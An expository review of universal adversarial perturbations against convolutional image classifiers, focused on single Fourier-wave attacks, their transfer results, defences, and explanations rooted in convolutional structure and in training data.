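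Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed DM-UAP in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. It also uses ImageNet training images. At each step, it slightly alters the substitute's weights and the images so that the substitute classifies the images more easily and is harder to fool. It then improves the perturbation against the altered weights and images. Computing one perturbation on VGG-16 took 2 hours and 21 minutes.

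Both groups computed perturbations on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 and tried each on the other four, which gives 20 pairings:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Average fool ratio over 20 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| PSP-UAP | Substitute's weights | 70.4% |
| DM-UAP | Substitute's weights and 10,000 images | 64.3% |
| DM-UAP | Substitute's weights and 500 images | 59.4% |

The black-box average of 70.1% that Lee and colleagues report covers only the perturbation computed on GoogLeNet. The averages also include some very similar networks. Perturbations computed on either VGG-16 or VGG-19 changed more than 90% of the other network's labels, while the one computed on VGG-19 changed only 49% of AlexNet's. On a second set of networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3), PSP-UAP averaged 56.1% over the 12 pairings.

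Four of the architectures in these tests also appear in Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet experiment, with the same ℓ∞ size of 10/255:

| Target | Single wave, chosen using the targets' heat maps | PSP-UAP, computed on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 58.8–76.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 38.7% | 53.0–57.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.7% | 76.6–94.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 36.8% | 54.6–66.1% |

The comparison is approximate because the groups used different trained copies of each network. Still, PSP-UAP did better on all four targets without querying them, whereas the choice of wave drew on measurements of the targets. Pretrained ImageNet networks are free to download, so an attacker can easily find a substitute for this task. The wave is more attractive when the attacker has no suitable substitute or wants a pattern that takes no computation.

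To test transfer between quite different designs, Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on four vision transformers, which don't rely on stacked convolutions, and applied them to the five convolutional networks. The average fool ratio ranged from 39.5% to 54.6%, depending on the transformer. Tsuzuku and Sato's experiment included no comparable test, since all four of its ImageNet networks are convolutional.

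### Substitutes trained on different images

The substitute and target networks usually share a training set and a list of classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that this makes universal attacks look stronger than they would be against an unknown system. To remove the overlap, they collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google, and trained substitutes on subsets of 2, 14 or 25 classes. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to fool the substitutes. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet.

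For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes trained on ImageNet itself. The table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy:

| Substitutes | 14 classes, separate images | 25 classes, separate images | ImageNet images and classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, two VGGs | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
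| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, two ResNets | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

With a single two-class substitute, the drop was only 20.5%. Sharing data and classes therefore helps the attacker, but an attacker with several substitutes can do well without it. With the better choice of class count, the separate-image attack still fell short, but by only 4 to 11 percentage points. These figures are drops in accuracy, not fool ratios, and the experiment covered only six kinds of object, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for PSP-UAP.

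With two-class substitutes, generators trained to produce one fixed pattern caused a drop of at most 14.3%, while those trained to produce many different patterns reached 20.5%. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that a fixed pattern fits the substitutes too closely. The single wave is also a fixed pattern, but it can overfit only slightly in this way because the attacker sets only its frequency and size. However, choosing the frequency using the target, or networks trained on the same images, can still give attackers an advantage they would not have against an unknown system.

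### Filtering and detecting a wave

Even with a good frequency, the attack is untargeted, because the search counts every changed label and the attacker doesn't choose the new one. At 10/255, at least half of ImageNet images keep their label, so the attacker can't rely on a particular picture being misread. The attack is better suited to lowering a system's overall accuracy, which the system's operator is more likely to notice. Stronger waves fool the network more often but are easier to see.

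A regular pattern should also be easy for a computer to find. In an N × N image, a wave of amplitude A adds a component of size A · N²/2 to one conjugate pair of Fourier coefficients in each channel and, apart from the effects of clipping, changes no others. If the image's pixel values have a standard deviation of s, its own coefficients have a root-mean-square size of about N · s, so the added component is about A · N/(2s) times as large as a typical coefficient. With A = 10/255 and s = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ratio is about 18 for a 224 × 224 image but only 2.5 for a 32 × 32 one. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so the wave stands out more than this at middle and high frequencies and less at the lowest.

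A defender could look for such a spike and set the pair of coefficients to zero. This would remove nearly all of the wave and little else, but it could damage photographs of blinds, fences or woven cloth, which have spikes of their own. An attacker could also respond by spreading the change over several frequencies.

Removing all high frequencies is a poorer defence. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network behind a filter that kept only the central 45 × 45 frequencies. It was 71% accurate on clean images, against 76% for the normal network, and 40% accurate on foggy images, against 57%. Such a filter still passes waves of up to 22 cycles, many of which are harmful to a normally trained network. Yin and colleagues make the same objection to JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence. If compression mainly removes high frequencies, an attacker can look for low-frequency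 perturbations that cause errors.

Recent defence tests provide little evidence about single waves. Zhang and colleagues tested DM-UAP's intricate patterns against three defences. The average fool ratio was 80.1% after JPEG compression, 50.9% after a network trained to clean images, and 39.7% after a diffusion model had added noise and removed it. Two older universal attacks each scored 37.8% against the diffusion model. The three attacks' ratios against the diffusion model are so close that the cleaning itself may have caused many of the label changes.

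*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) includes a "frequency attack", which it attributes to Yin and colleagues. The paper's detector rounds pixel values to nearby prime numbers using a secret key, then compares an image's nearest neighbours after rounding with its nearest neighbours in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly classified 95.1% of inputs as clean or attacked. Four older detectors scored between 49.7% and 50.0%, no better than guessing if half the inputs were clean. One of these, feature squeezing, checks whether smoothing an image over 2 × 2 pixels changes the network's output. Feature squeezing may have failed because broad stripes would largely survive that smoothing.

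This result is still hard to apply to the single Fourier attack, because Kaul and colleagues define the frequency attack as a change to the image's Fourier transform with a noise strength of 0.05 and don't specify that it uses one wave. A detector that examines the Fourier transform directly would be a more natural choice. *SpectralDefense* (2021) describes one and cites Tsuzuku and Sato's attack, but its test data come from five attack methods that are more common.

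*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of Fourier noise on two InternVL 3 models, which take both images and text. The noise was random within a narrow band of frequencies and equally strong in every band. It reduced accuracy more in the bands where the models were more sensitive to contrast, which shows that the harm still depends on frequency in these newer models. The single Fourier attack uses a fixed wave rather than random noise, so these tests don't measure its fool ratio.

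Tsuzuku and Sato, and Yin and colleagues, tested networks that they ran themselves. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report that a universal pattern worked against Microsoft Azure, a commercial cloud service. They computed the pattern from predicted labels alone and gave it a stripe-like texture. Their attack closely resembles the single-wave attack in the access it needs and the look of its pattern, but it doesn't establish how well a plain sinusoid would do against a deployed service.

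## The case that convolution itself creates the weakness

Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the weakness to the architecture of convolutional networks, an explanation called structural sensitivity. They prove that in any stack of convolutional layers without nonlinearities, whatever the weights, the input directions that the layers stretch most and least are waves. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof applies to them only to the extent that an older hypothesis holds, that trained networks behave almost linearly.

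### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear. Earlier explanations were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting.

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the perturbation, then

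w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

The perturbation changes the output by w · η. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the output increases most when every input with a positive weight is raised by ε and every input with a negative weight is lowered by the same amount. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, this increase is ε · m · n. For a fixed ε, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels.

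For example, suppose a unit whose input is a whole 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, has weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. If every value changes by 10/255 and each change is aligned with its weight, meaning it has the same sign, the output moves by about 59. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by only about 0.15. The aligned perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect, although both have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size.

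Goodfellow and colleagues extend this to deep networks because designers choose nearly linear components, such as ReLUs, to make training easier. This reasoning led to FGSM, a one-step gradient attack that treats the loss as linear. With pixel changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made a network with piecewise linear units misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. When they varied the step size for one digit, the class scores changed along nearly straight lines with a few bends.

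The hypothesis also explains why one perturbation can work on many images. The term w · η does not contain x, so the direction of the perturbation matters more than the image it starts from. Explaining transfer between networks requires a further assumption that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took perturbed digits that fooled both the piecewise linear network and a purely linear classifier. The two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when a strongly nonlinear classifier replaced the linear one. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but not the only one.

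This doesn't tell us what an aligned perturbation looks like. For a general network, an attacker would need to know the weights to find out. Tsuzuku and Sato show that convolution narrows the possibilities even when the weights are unknown.

### What a convolution does to a wave

A one-dimensional image of eight pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Take the filter (1, 0, −1), which subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from its left neighbour:

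y(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n + 1).

With wrap-around edges, the left neighbour of pixel 0 is pixel 7. Written as a matrix, the layer is

```
 0 -1  0  0  0  0  0  1
 1  0 -1  0  0  0  0  0
 0  1  0 -1  0  0  0  0
 0  0  1  0 -1  0  0  0
 0  0  0  1  0 -1  0  0
 0  0  0  0  1  0 -1  0
 0  0  0  0  0  1  0 -1
-1  0  0  0  0  0  1  0
```

Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, so the matrix is circulant.

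Now let the input be the wave with k cycles, exp(2π√−1 · kn/8). Moving one pixel to the left or right multiplies a wave by a fixed factor, so

y(n) = [exp(−2π√−1 · k/8) − exp(2π√−1 · k/8)] · exp(2π√−1 · kn/8) = −2√−1 · sin(2πk/8) · exp(2π√−1 · kn/8).

The factor in front of the wave does not depend on n, so the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant. This means the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the constant is its eigenvalue. The size of the constant, 2|sin(2πk/8)|, is the filter's frequency response.

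For k = 2, a cosine with two cycles has the pixel values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and the filter turns them into 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2. The stripes keep the same frequency but are twice as strong and shifted by a quarter of a cycle. In contrast, the filter turns a single bright pixel, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, into a different pattern, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, which the next layer will spread further.

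Other filters multiply the same waves by different constants. A filter with weight h(p) on the pixel p places to the right multiplies wave k by the sum of h(p) · exp(2π√−1 · kp/N) over all p. Training can change these constants, but the waves remain eigenvectors.

The waves are also singular vectors because a circulant matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the layer stretches the wave with the largest response the most.

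In two dimensions, the matrix has N² rows and consists of N × N blocks. Each block is circulant, and each row of blocks is the previous row shifted by one place, so the matrix is doubly block circulant. Its eigenvectors are the two-dimensional waves (i, j) because, as before, a shift in either direction only multiplies a wave by a constant.

### One small matrix for each frequency

In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), Sedghi, Gupta and Long extended the analysis to real layers, which have several input and output channels. Bibi and colleagues independently found a closely related result.

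Suppose an image contains the wave (i, j) with strength a₁ in the red channel, a₂ in the green and a₃ in the blue. Each output channel has a separate filter for each colour, and it adds up the three filtered images. Every filter returns the same wave times a constant, so output channel c contains the wave (i, j) with strength

H(c, 1) · a₁ + H(c, 2) · a₂ + H(c, 3) · a₃,

where H(c, d) is the response at this frequency of the filter from input channel d to output channel c. These responses form a small matrix G(i, j), with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. No other frequency enters the sum. The whole layer is therefore equivalent to N² small matrices that work side by side, and its singular values are those of all the small matrices taken together.

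This makes an unwieldy calculation practical. A layer with 16 input and 16 output channels on a 64 × 64 feature map is a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, report that this was the largest matrix they decomposed directly before memory became the limit. Splitting it by frequency gives 4,096 matrices of size 16 × 16.

Sedghi and colleagues wanted to control how much layers amplify signals during training, and did not study waves as an attack. But they computed the singular values of each layer in a trained ResNet. The first layer's values were much larger than those of the other layers. Most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, so individual layers preserve or amplify many directions. The plots order the values by size, so they don't show which frequencies have the large ones.

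Tsuzuku and Sato's Proposition 1 is this decomposition, and they credit the proof to Sedghi and colleagues. In matrix form, a convolutional layer M is

M = (I ⊗ Q) · L · (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ.

From right to left, (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ takes the Fourier transform of every input channel, L mixes the channels at each frequency separately, and I ⊗ Q turns the result back into feature maps. The superscript H is the conjugate transpose, which undoes Q because Q is unitary.

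### Why stacking layers keeps the waves separate

Proposition 2 extends the result from one layer to a stack of convolutions with stride 1 and no nonlinear step between them. In the product of two layers, the first layer's return from frequencies to pixels stands next to the second layer's Fourier transform:

(I ⊗ Q) · L₂ · (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ · (I ⊗ Q) · L₁ · (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ = (I ⊗ Q) · L₂ · L₁ · (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ.

The two middle factors cancel. This happens between every pair of neighbouring layers, so d layers reduce to one Fourier transform, the product of L₁ to L_d, and one inverse transform. None of the L matrices moves anything from one frequency to another, and neither does their product. At frequency (i, j), the stack acts as the small matrix

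G_d(i, j) · … · G₂(i, j) · G₁(i, j).

Let a be a right singular vector of this small matrix, with singular value σ. For a colour image, a has three entries, a₁, a₂ and a₃. They define a pattern that puts the wave (i, j) into the three channels with those strengths. The stack maps this pattern to the same wave with new channel strengths and multiplies its norm by σ. Patterns with different frequencies are orthogonal because their waves are, and patterns with the same frequency are orthogonal because their vectors a are. There are three patterns for each of the N² frequencies, or 3N² in all, which is the number of values in the image. The patterns therefore form a complete set of right singular vectors for the whole stack.

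The input that a linear convolutional network amplifies most is a single wave with some weight on each colour, however many layers and channels the network has. In a fully connected linear network, it could be any pattern.

Tsuzuku and Sato write that the singular vectors "can" take this form because the choice is not always unique. When two singular vectors have the same singular value, any combination of them is also a singular vector. Filters have real weights, so a wave and its conjugate always share their singular values, and their sum is a real-valued striped image that is also a singular vector. The result about complex waves therefore applies to patterns an attacker can add to a photograph.

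The colour weights can also be complex, in which case the red stripes are slightly offset from the green ones. The single Fourier attack adds the same stripes to all three channels, which makes them grey. Because it searches for the best frequency but not the best colours, it would not necessarily find the input that the network stretches most, even if the network were linear.

### How depth sharpens the preference

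Every singular vector in the set is a wave, including those that the network stretches least. The proposition gives the shape of the sensitive directions, but says nothing about how much the responses differ. Depth offers one reason why they might differ a great deal. In the example with the filter (1, 0, −1), each further layer multiplies a wave by the same response again:

| Cycles k | Response of one layer | Response of five layers |
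|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The waves with 5, 6 and 7 cycles are the conjugates of those with 3, 2 and 1, and have the same responses. One layer stretches the wave k = 2 only 1.4 times as much as k = 1, but after five layers the ratio is 5.7. If many layers stretch the same frequencies more than others, a modest difference in each layer can thus become a large one across the network.

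The effect is less certain in a network with many channels, because successive small matrices may amplify different channel combinations, or different layers may amplify different frequencies most. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights usually has all its singular values within a fixed range. If a layer amplifies some frequencies much more than others, that difference therefore has to come from the learned weights.

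Small filters also spread the preference over neighbouring frequencies, because waves of similar frequency look almost the same across a few pixels. On a 32-pixel image, the filter (1, 0, −1) amplifies the wave with 8 cycles most, by a factor of 2, but the factor for 7 or 9 cycles is still 1.96. Even after five layers, the factors are 32 and 29.

Tsuzuku and Sato checked this with single layers of 3 × 3 filters on 32 × 32 inputs. They trained each layer to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, such as (8, 8) or (12, 12), and then measured its response to all the others. The layers also responded strongly to waves near the target. This would explain why the fool ratios of real networks form bright patches instead of isolated points.

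### Skip connections, normalisation and stride

The networks that Tsuzuku and Sato attacked contain more than plain convolutions, so they extended the result to other common components.

A skip connection replaces a layer's matrix M with M + I, where I is the identity matrix. The identity leaves every wave unchanged, so M + I still keeps the frequencies separate, and Proposition 3 follows. At each frequency, G(i, j) becomes G(i, j) + I.

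Adding a skip connection around each layer leaves the set of singular vectors unchanged, but in this example it makes the amplification of different frequencies less uneven. With the skip connection, the filter (1, 0, −1) has a response of √(1 + 4 sin²(2πk/8)), which is 1.73 at k = 1 and 2.24 at k = 2. Five such layers amplify the two waves by factors of 15.6 and 55.9, a ratio of 3.6, compared with 5.7 for the plain stack. Waves that the filter alone would have removed now pass through unchanged.

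During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. At test time it uses fixed values, so it multiplies every position in a channel by the same number and adds the same constant. The multiplication only rescales the rows of the small matrices, and the constant cancels out of the difference between the outputs with and without the wave. A convolution followed by normalisation is therefore equivalent to another convolution (Proposition 4).

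Stride is the only component that mixes frequencies. A layer with stride 2 is equivalent to one with stride 1 followed by discarding every second output. On an eight-pixel image, the five-cycle wave is the one-cycle wave with its sign reversed at every odd position. Discarding the odd positions makes the two waves identical, so later layers receive the same input from both.

Two waves become identical under stride s if their frequencies differ by multiples of N/s horizontally, vertically or both. Each group contains s² waves. For example, with a 32 × 32 input and stride 2, (3, 5) is grouped with (19, 5), (3, 21) and (19, 21). The *Appendix of On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, published with the conference version, expresses the discarding step as a row of identity matrices in its proof. Multiplying by this row adds up the coefficients of the waves in each group.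 The small matrices of a group then merge into one wider matrix, whose singular vectors combine up to s² waves. This result is Proposition 5, which also covers average pooling.

A layer with the filter (1, 0, −1) and stride 2 can stretch such a combination more than its parts. It computes outputs only at even positions, and each output depends only on the odd pixels on either side, so changing an even pixel has no effect. Subtracting the five-cycle wave from the one-cycle wave cancels the even pixels exactly, and the layer stretches the result √2 times as much as either wave alone.

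In two dimensions, four waves that equally share the same total ℓ2 size have half the amplitude each, so even if their outputs line up perfectly, together they produce at most twice the output of the best one. The best single wave therefore achieves at least half of the maximum stretching in a layer with stride 2. But strides multiply from layer to layer, so two layers with stride 2 produce groups of 16 waves, and the guarantee falls to a quarter. Tsuzuku and Sato accordingly describe the sensitive directions of networks with strides as combinations of a few waves.

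### The predictions of structural sensitivity

If the account is right, different architectures should share their candidate directions. The filters in a VGG and a ResNet have different weights, but for a given image size both networks have the same list of waves. The same pattern can fool both if they are sensitive to the same frequency and roughly the same colour weighting. Without convolution, they would have to be sensitive to the same direction in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that the structure of convolutional networks might also explain some known properties of universal perturbations.

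A wave should also work on many images. In a linear stack, M(x + v) = Mx + Mv, so the perturbation v changes the final feature maps by Mv for every image x. With stride 1, shifting the wave changes only the phase of Mv. The attacker therefore doesn't need to tailor the wave to an image or align it with one, which fits the success of a fixed wave on CIFAR and ImageNet.

Changing a single pixel should have a weak effect. A single bright pixel contains every frequency in equal amounts, so a linear network stretches it by the root mean square of its responses to all the waves. In the five-layer example, this is 16.5, about half the 32 for the wave it stretches most. The gap is larger when the network is sensitive to fewer frequencies. If a network responded equally to 1% of waves and not at all to the rest, it would stretch a single pixel one tenth as much as one of those waves. The results on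 CIFAR agree with this: the perturbations were of similar ℓ2 size, and single pixels had fool ratios of almost 0%. The same reasoning predicts a weak effect for random noise.

Networks without convolution should be less sensitive to waves. The singular vectors of a fully connected layer can be any orthogonal set of patterns, so any preference for smooth stripes would have to come from the training images or the training process. Tsuzuku and Sato first tested this prediction on a fully connected network, and its heat map mostly lacked bright patches.

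The single-pixel prediction does little to single out convolution as the cause, because any explanation in which networks are sensitive to patterns covering the whole image would also predict that changing one pixel has little effect. Comparing networks with and without convolution is more informative, because convolution is the one component the derivation is about.

### Wrap-around edges and linearity

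The derivation assumes that filters wrap around the edges of the image, but most real networks pad with zeros. Zero padding makes the matrix Toeplitz rather than circulant. Its diagonals are still constant, but weights that pass the edge disappear instead of returning on the other side. As *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out, the matrix then no longer splits exactly into frequencies.

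In the eight-pixel example, zero padding turns the two-cycle cosine into 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −1. Only the last value differs from the wrap-around result. The largest singular value falls from 2 to 1.88. The error shrinks on larger images because the edges make up a smaller share of them. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, proved an upper limit on the largest singular value of a zero-padded layer. This limit equals their limit for the wrap-around layer times a correction factor that approaches 1 as the image grows.

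Van Betteray and colleagues compared all the singular values of layers with 16 channels under both kinds of padding. The two sets clearly differed for 4 × 4 inputs, but the difference had faded by 32 × 32. The approximation should therefore be good in the early layers of an image classifier and poorer in the last ones, where a ResNet-50 has feature maps of only 7 × 7. They compared only singular values, so their results don't show how closely the singular vectors resemble waves.

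Linearity is the stronger assumption. A ReLU turns a pure wave into a mixture of frequencies, and no version of Proposition 2 holds for a stack of convolutions with ReLUs between them. The argument works only if real networks are close enough to linear, over changes as large as the perturbation, for the linear result to carry over.

Some recent theory supports this for untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel studied convolutional networks with random weights that sort images into two classes. They proved that a single gradient step usually changes the predicted class, and that the step can be as small as the order of the image's ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the input dimension. One step is enough because the gradient barely changes near the image, so the network is nearly linear there. To prove this, they bounded the singular values of each layer by splitting it into frequencies,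 much as Sedghi and colleagues did. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

Measurements on ReLU networks are less favourable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM-perturbed versions lie in different linear regions, so some ReLUs switch on or off between them. It also reports that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in a random direction. The paper treats these results as refuting the linear hypothesis. They rule out exact linearity over such distances, but a network can remain approximately linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if its slope changes little at each one.

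Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail in deep nonlinear networks, but they still expect some waves to strongly disturb a network's hidden features. They rely on experiments to show that these disturbances also change the network's predictions.

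## The case that data and training create the weakness

Convolution makes waves the candidate directions, but the learned weights determine which waves a network amplifies. A second explanation of the weakness is therefore that training on particular images makes the network sensitive to particular waves. If fine vertical stripes help to tell one class from another, the network learns to respond to them. Stripes that an attacker adds then shift the class scores just as real ones would.

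### Frequencies that help on ordinary test images

Yin and colleagues argue that standard training does not favor robustness. A network can lower its training loss by using any pattern that correlates with the right label. Ordinary test images contain the same patterns, so relying on a fragile one doesn't reduce accuracy until something disturbs it. Their simplest example is a version of MNIST in which the position of one pixel encodes the digit. A network can get every label right from that pixel, but it performs poorly when the pixel is missing.

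To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. One filter kept only the lowest frequencies, leaving blurred blobs of colour. Accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Another filter kept only the highest frequencies, leaving almost blank images whose detail was so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to show it in print. Networks classified about 50% of these images correctly.

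Each network saw the same kind of filtered image in training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that these frequencies carry useful information, but not that a network trained on normal photographs uses them. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) provides that evidence by filtering only the test images. A ResNet-50 with standard training was 94.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 78.1% on images that kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles, and to 18.6% when the limit was 5 cycles. A ResNet-50 trained to rely on low frequencies still scored 78.3% at the 5-cycle limit. Broad patterns were therefore enough for most of the task, but the standard network depended on finer ones.

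Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) extended this to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, where they searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Each of the six search stages keeps 60% of the remaining spectrum, favouring the sets that give the lowest loss, so about 5% of the frequencies are left at the end. Both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some classes from these frequencies alone. In five repeated searches on CIFAR-10, the frequencies selected for the aeroplane class varied, but they produced similar stripes at different angles. This suggests that a network can rely on a family of similar waves instead of a fixed set of frequencies.

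### One architecture trained in three ways

If training determines which waves are harmful, changing the training should change the Fourier heat map even when the architecture stays the same. Yin and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The first had standard training. For the second, they added Gaussian noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third had adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images that an attack has perturbed.

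They then added every wave, at an amplitude of about 45/255, to 1,000 random test images.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Sensitivity to waves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | High at all but the lowest frequencies |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | Much lower at high frequencies, higher at the lowest |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | Much lower at high frequencies, higher at the lowest |

A test with random noise showed the same pattern. When the noise contained only the lowest 3 × 3 frequencies, the network with standard training made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks, but the other two did far better when the noise contained high frequencies. On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise shifted the sensitivity of a ResNet-50 in the same direction.

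Gaussian noise training probably works this way because noise has equal strength at all frequencies, while photographs are strongest at low ones. The noise obscures fine detail first, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns. Adversarial training is harder to explain. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found that the perturbations in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency, yet robustness increased most at high frequencies. They suggest that small shifts of the training images can make a network drop features in directions quite different from those of the shifts.

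The comparison suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation. All three networks have the same layers and filter sizes, and Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions give them the same list of waves. Those propositions hold for any weights, so they can't explain why one network is vulnerable to fine stripes and another to broad ones. Training against perturbations is expected to reduce sensitivity overall. The increase in sensitivity at the lowest frequencies is more informative because neither training method aims for it.

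The networks also remained sensitive to waves of some kind, so the result isn't evidence against the claim that convolution makes waves the natural directions of weakness.

### Changing the images

Krishnamachari and colleagues compared networks trained on different datasets. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image and measured how much of its squared magnitude fell in each ring of similar frequencies. On average over 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 was most sensitive to high frequencies, while one trained on SVHN was most sensitive to low ones. Both datasets have 32 × 32 images, so the same frequencies were available in each.

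High-frequency rings contain more waves than low-frequency ones, which inflates their totals, but this affects both datasets equally. A test with single waves also agreed with the gradients. In that test, the CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at medium to high frequencies and the SVHN network at low to medium ones. The training schedules also differed somewhat, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

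In a further experiment, Krishnamachari and colleagues kept the images and architecture fixed but added a training penalty whenever the gradient contained frequencies outside a chosen band. This made a CIFAR-10 network most sensitive to low, medium or high frequencies, depending on the band, and the errors caused by single waves shifted accordingly. Clean accuracy was 87.1% for the low band, 90.6% for the medium and 93.5% for the high. The same architecture can therefore learn several fairly accurate solutions that are vulnerable to different waves.

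### Boundaries along useful directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a more general account based on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a network's answer switches from one class to another. They claim that a network places boundaries only along directions that help to separate the training classes. For each image, they estimated the margin, the ℓ2 size of the smallest change that alters the label, while allowing only changes in certain directions.

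They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction carried information about the class and the others held noise. They rotated the data at random so that the useful direction had no special form. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, but 102 in the space spanned by three random directions at right angles to it.

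Researchers measured the margin, the smallest change that moves an image to the network's decision boundary, while limiting the change to groups of cosine waves with neighbouring frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly similar across frequencies, which suggests that the network used the whole spectrum.

These differences might still have come from the architecture, so the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones, so the architecture or the training algorithm may also have contributed, to a smaller degree. On CIFAR-10, the effect was hard to see because the margins were already similar across frequencies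 before the swap.

For CIFAR-10, they instead removed the high frequencies from the training images, keeping only a 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 cosine coefficients. A DenseNet trained on these images became almost insensitive to high frequencies. A network already trained on normal images also lost its high-frequency boundaries after a few more epochs on filtered ones, so it kept those boundaries only while the training images contained high frequencies.

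The margin experiments are only indirect evidence about universal waves because, like FGSM, they find a new perturbation for each image and don't test stripes in one fixed position. Small margins at a frequency suggest that a wave at that frequency might fool the network, and the single-wave tests by Yin and colleagues and by Krishnamachari and colleagues show that a wave chosen without regard to the image can do so.

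### Why gradient descent can favour a few frequencies

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others even when the training objective doesn't explicitly favor them. This tendency is called implicit bias. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that convolution changes this bias in a way that involves Fourier components.

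They studied linear networks with one output, whose sign gives one of two classes. However many layers it has, such a network computes

f(x) = β · x,

where β is a single pattern with as many entries as the image has pixels. A fully connected network and a convolutional one can both produce any β. For data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent nevertheless takes them to different solutions. In both cases, it heads towards small weights that still classify every training example with a fixed safety margin, but the two architectures need different weights to build the same β.

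In a fully connected network, the penalty on β depends only on its ℓ2 norm. This norm is the same in the pixel and Fourier bases, so the network is not biased toward either.

A two-layer convolutional network builds β separately at each frequency. Let β̂(k) be the coefficient of β at frequency k, scaled so that the transform preserves ℓ2 size. To obtain a coefficient of magnitude b, the two layers need coefficients whose magnitudes multiply to b. The sum of their squares is smallest when both are √b, and it is then 2b. Adding up all the frequencies gives a total cost of

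2 · Σₖ |β̂(k)|.

With L layers, each contributes the L-th root of b, and the cost becomes L · Σₖ |β̂(k)|^(2/L).

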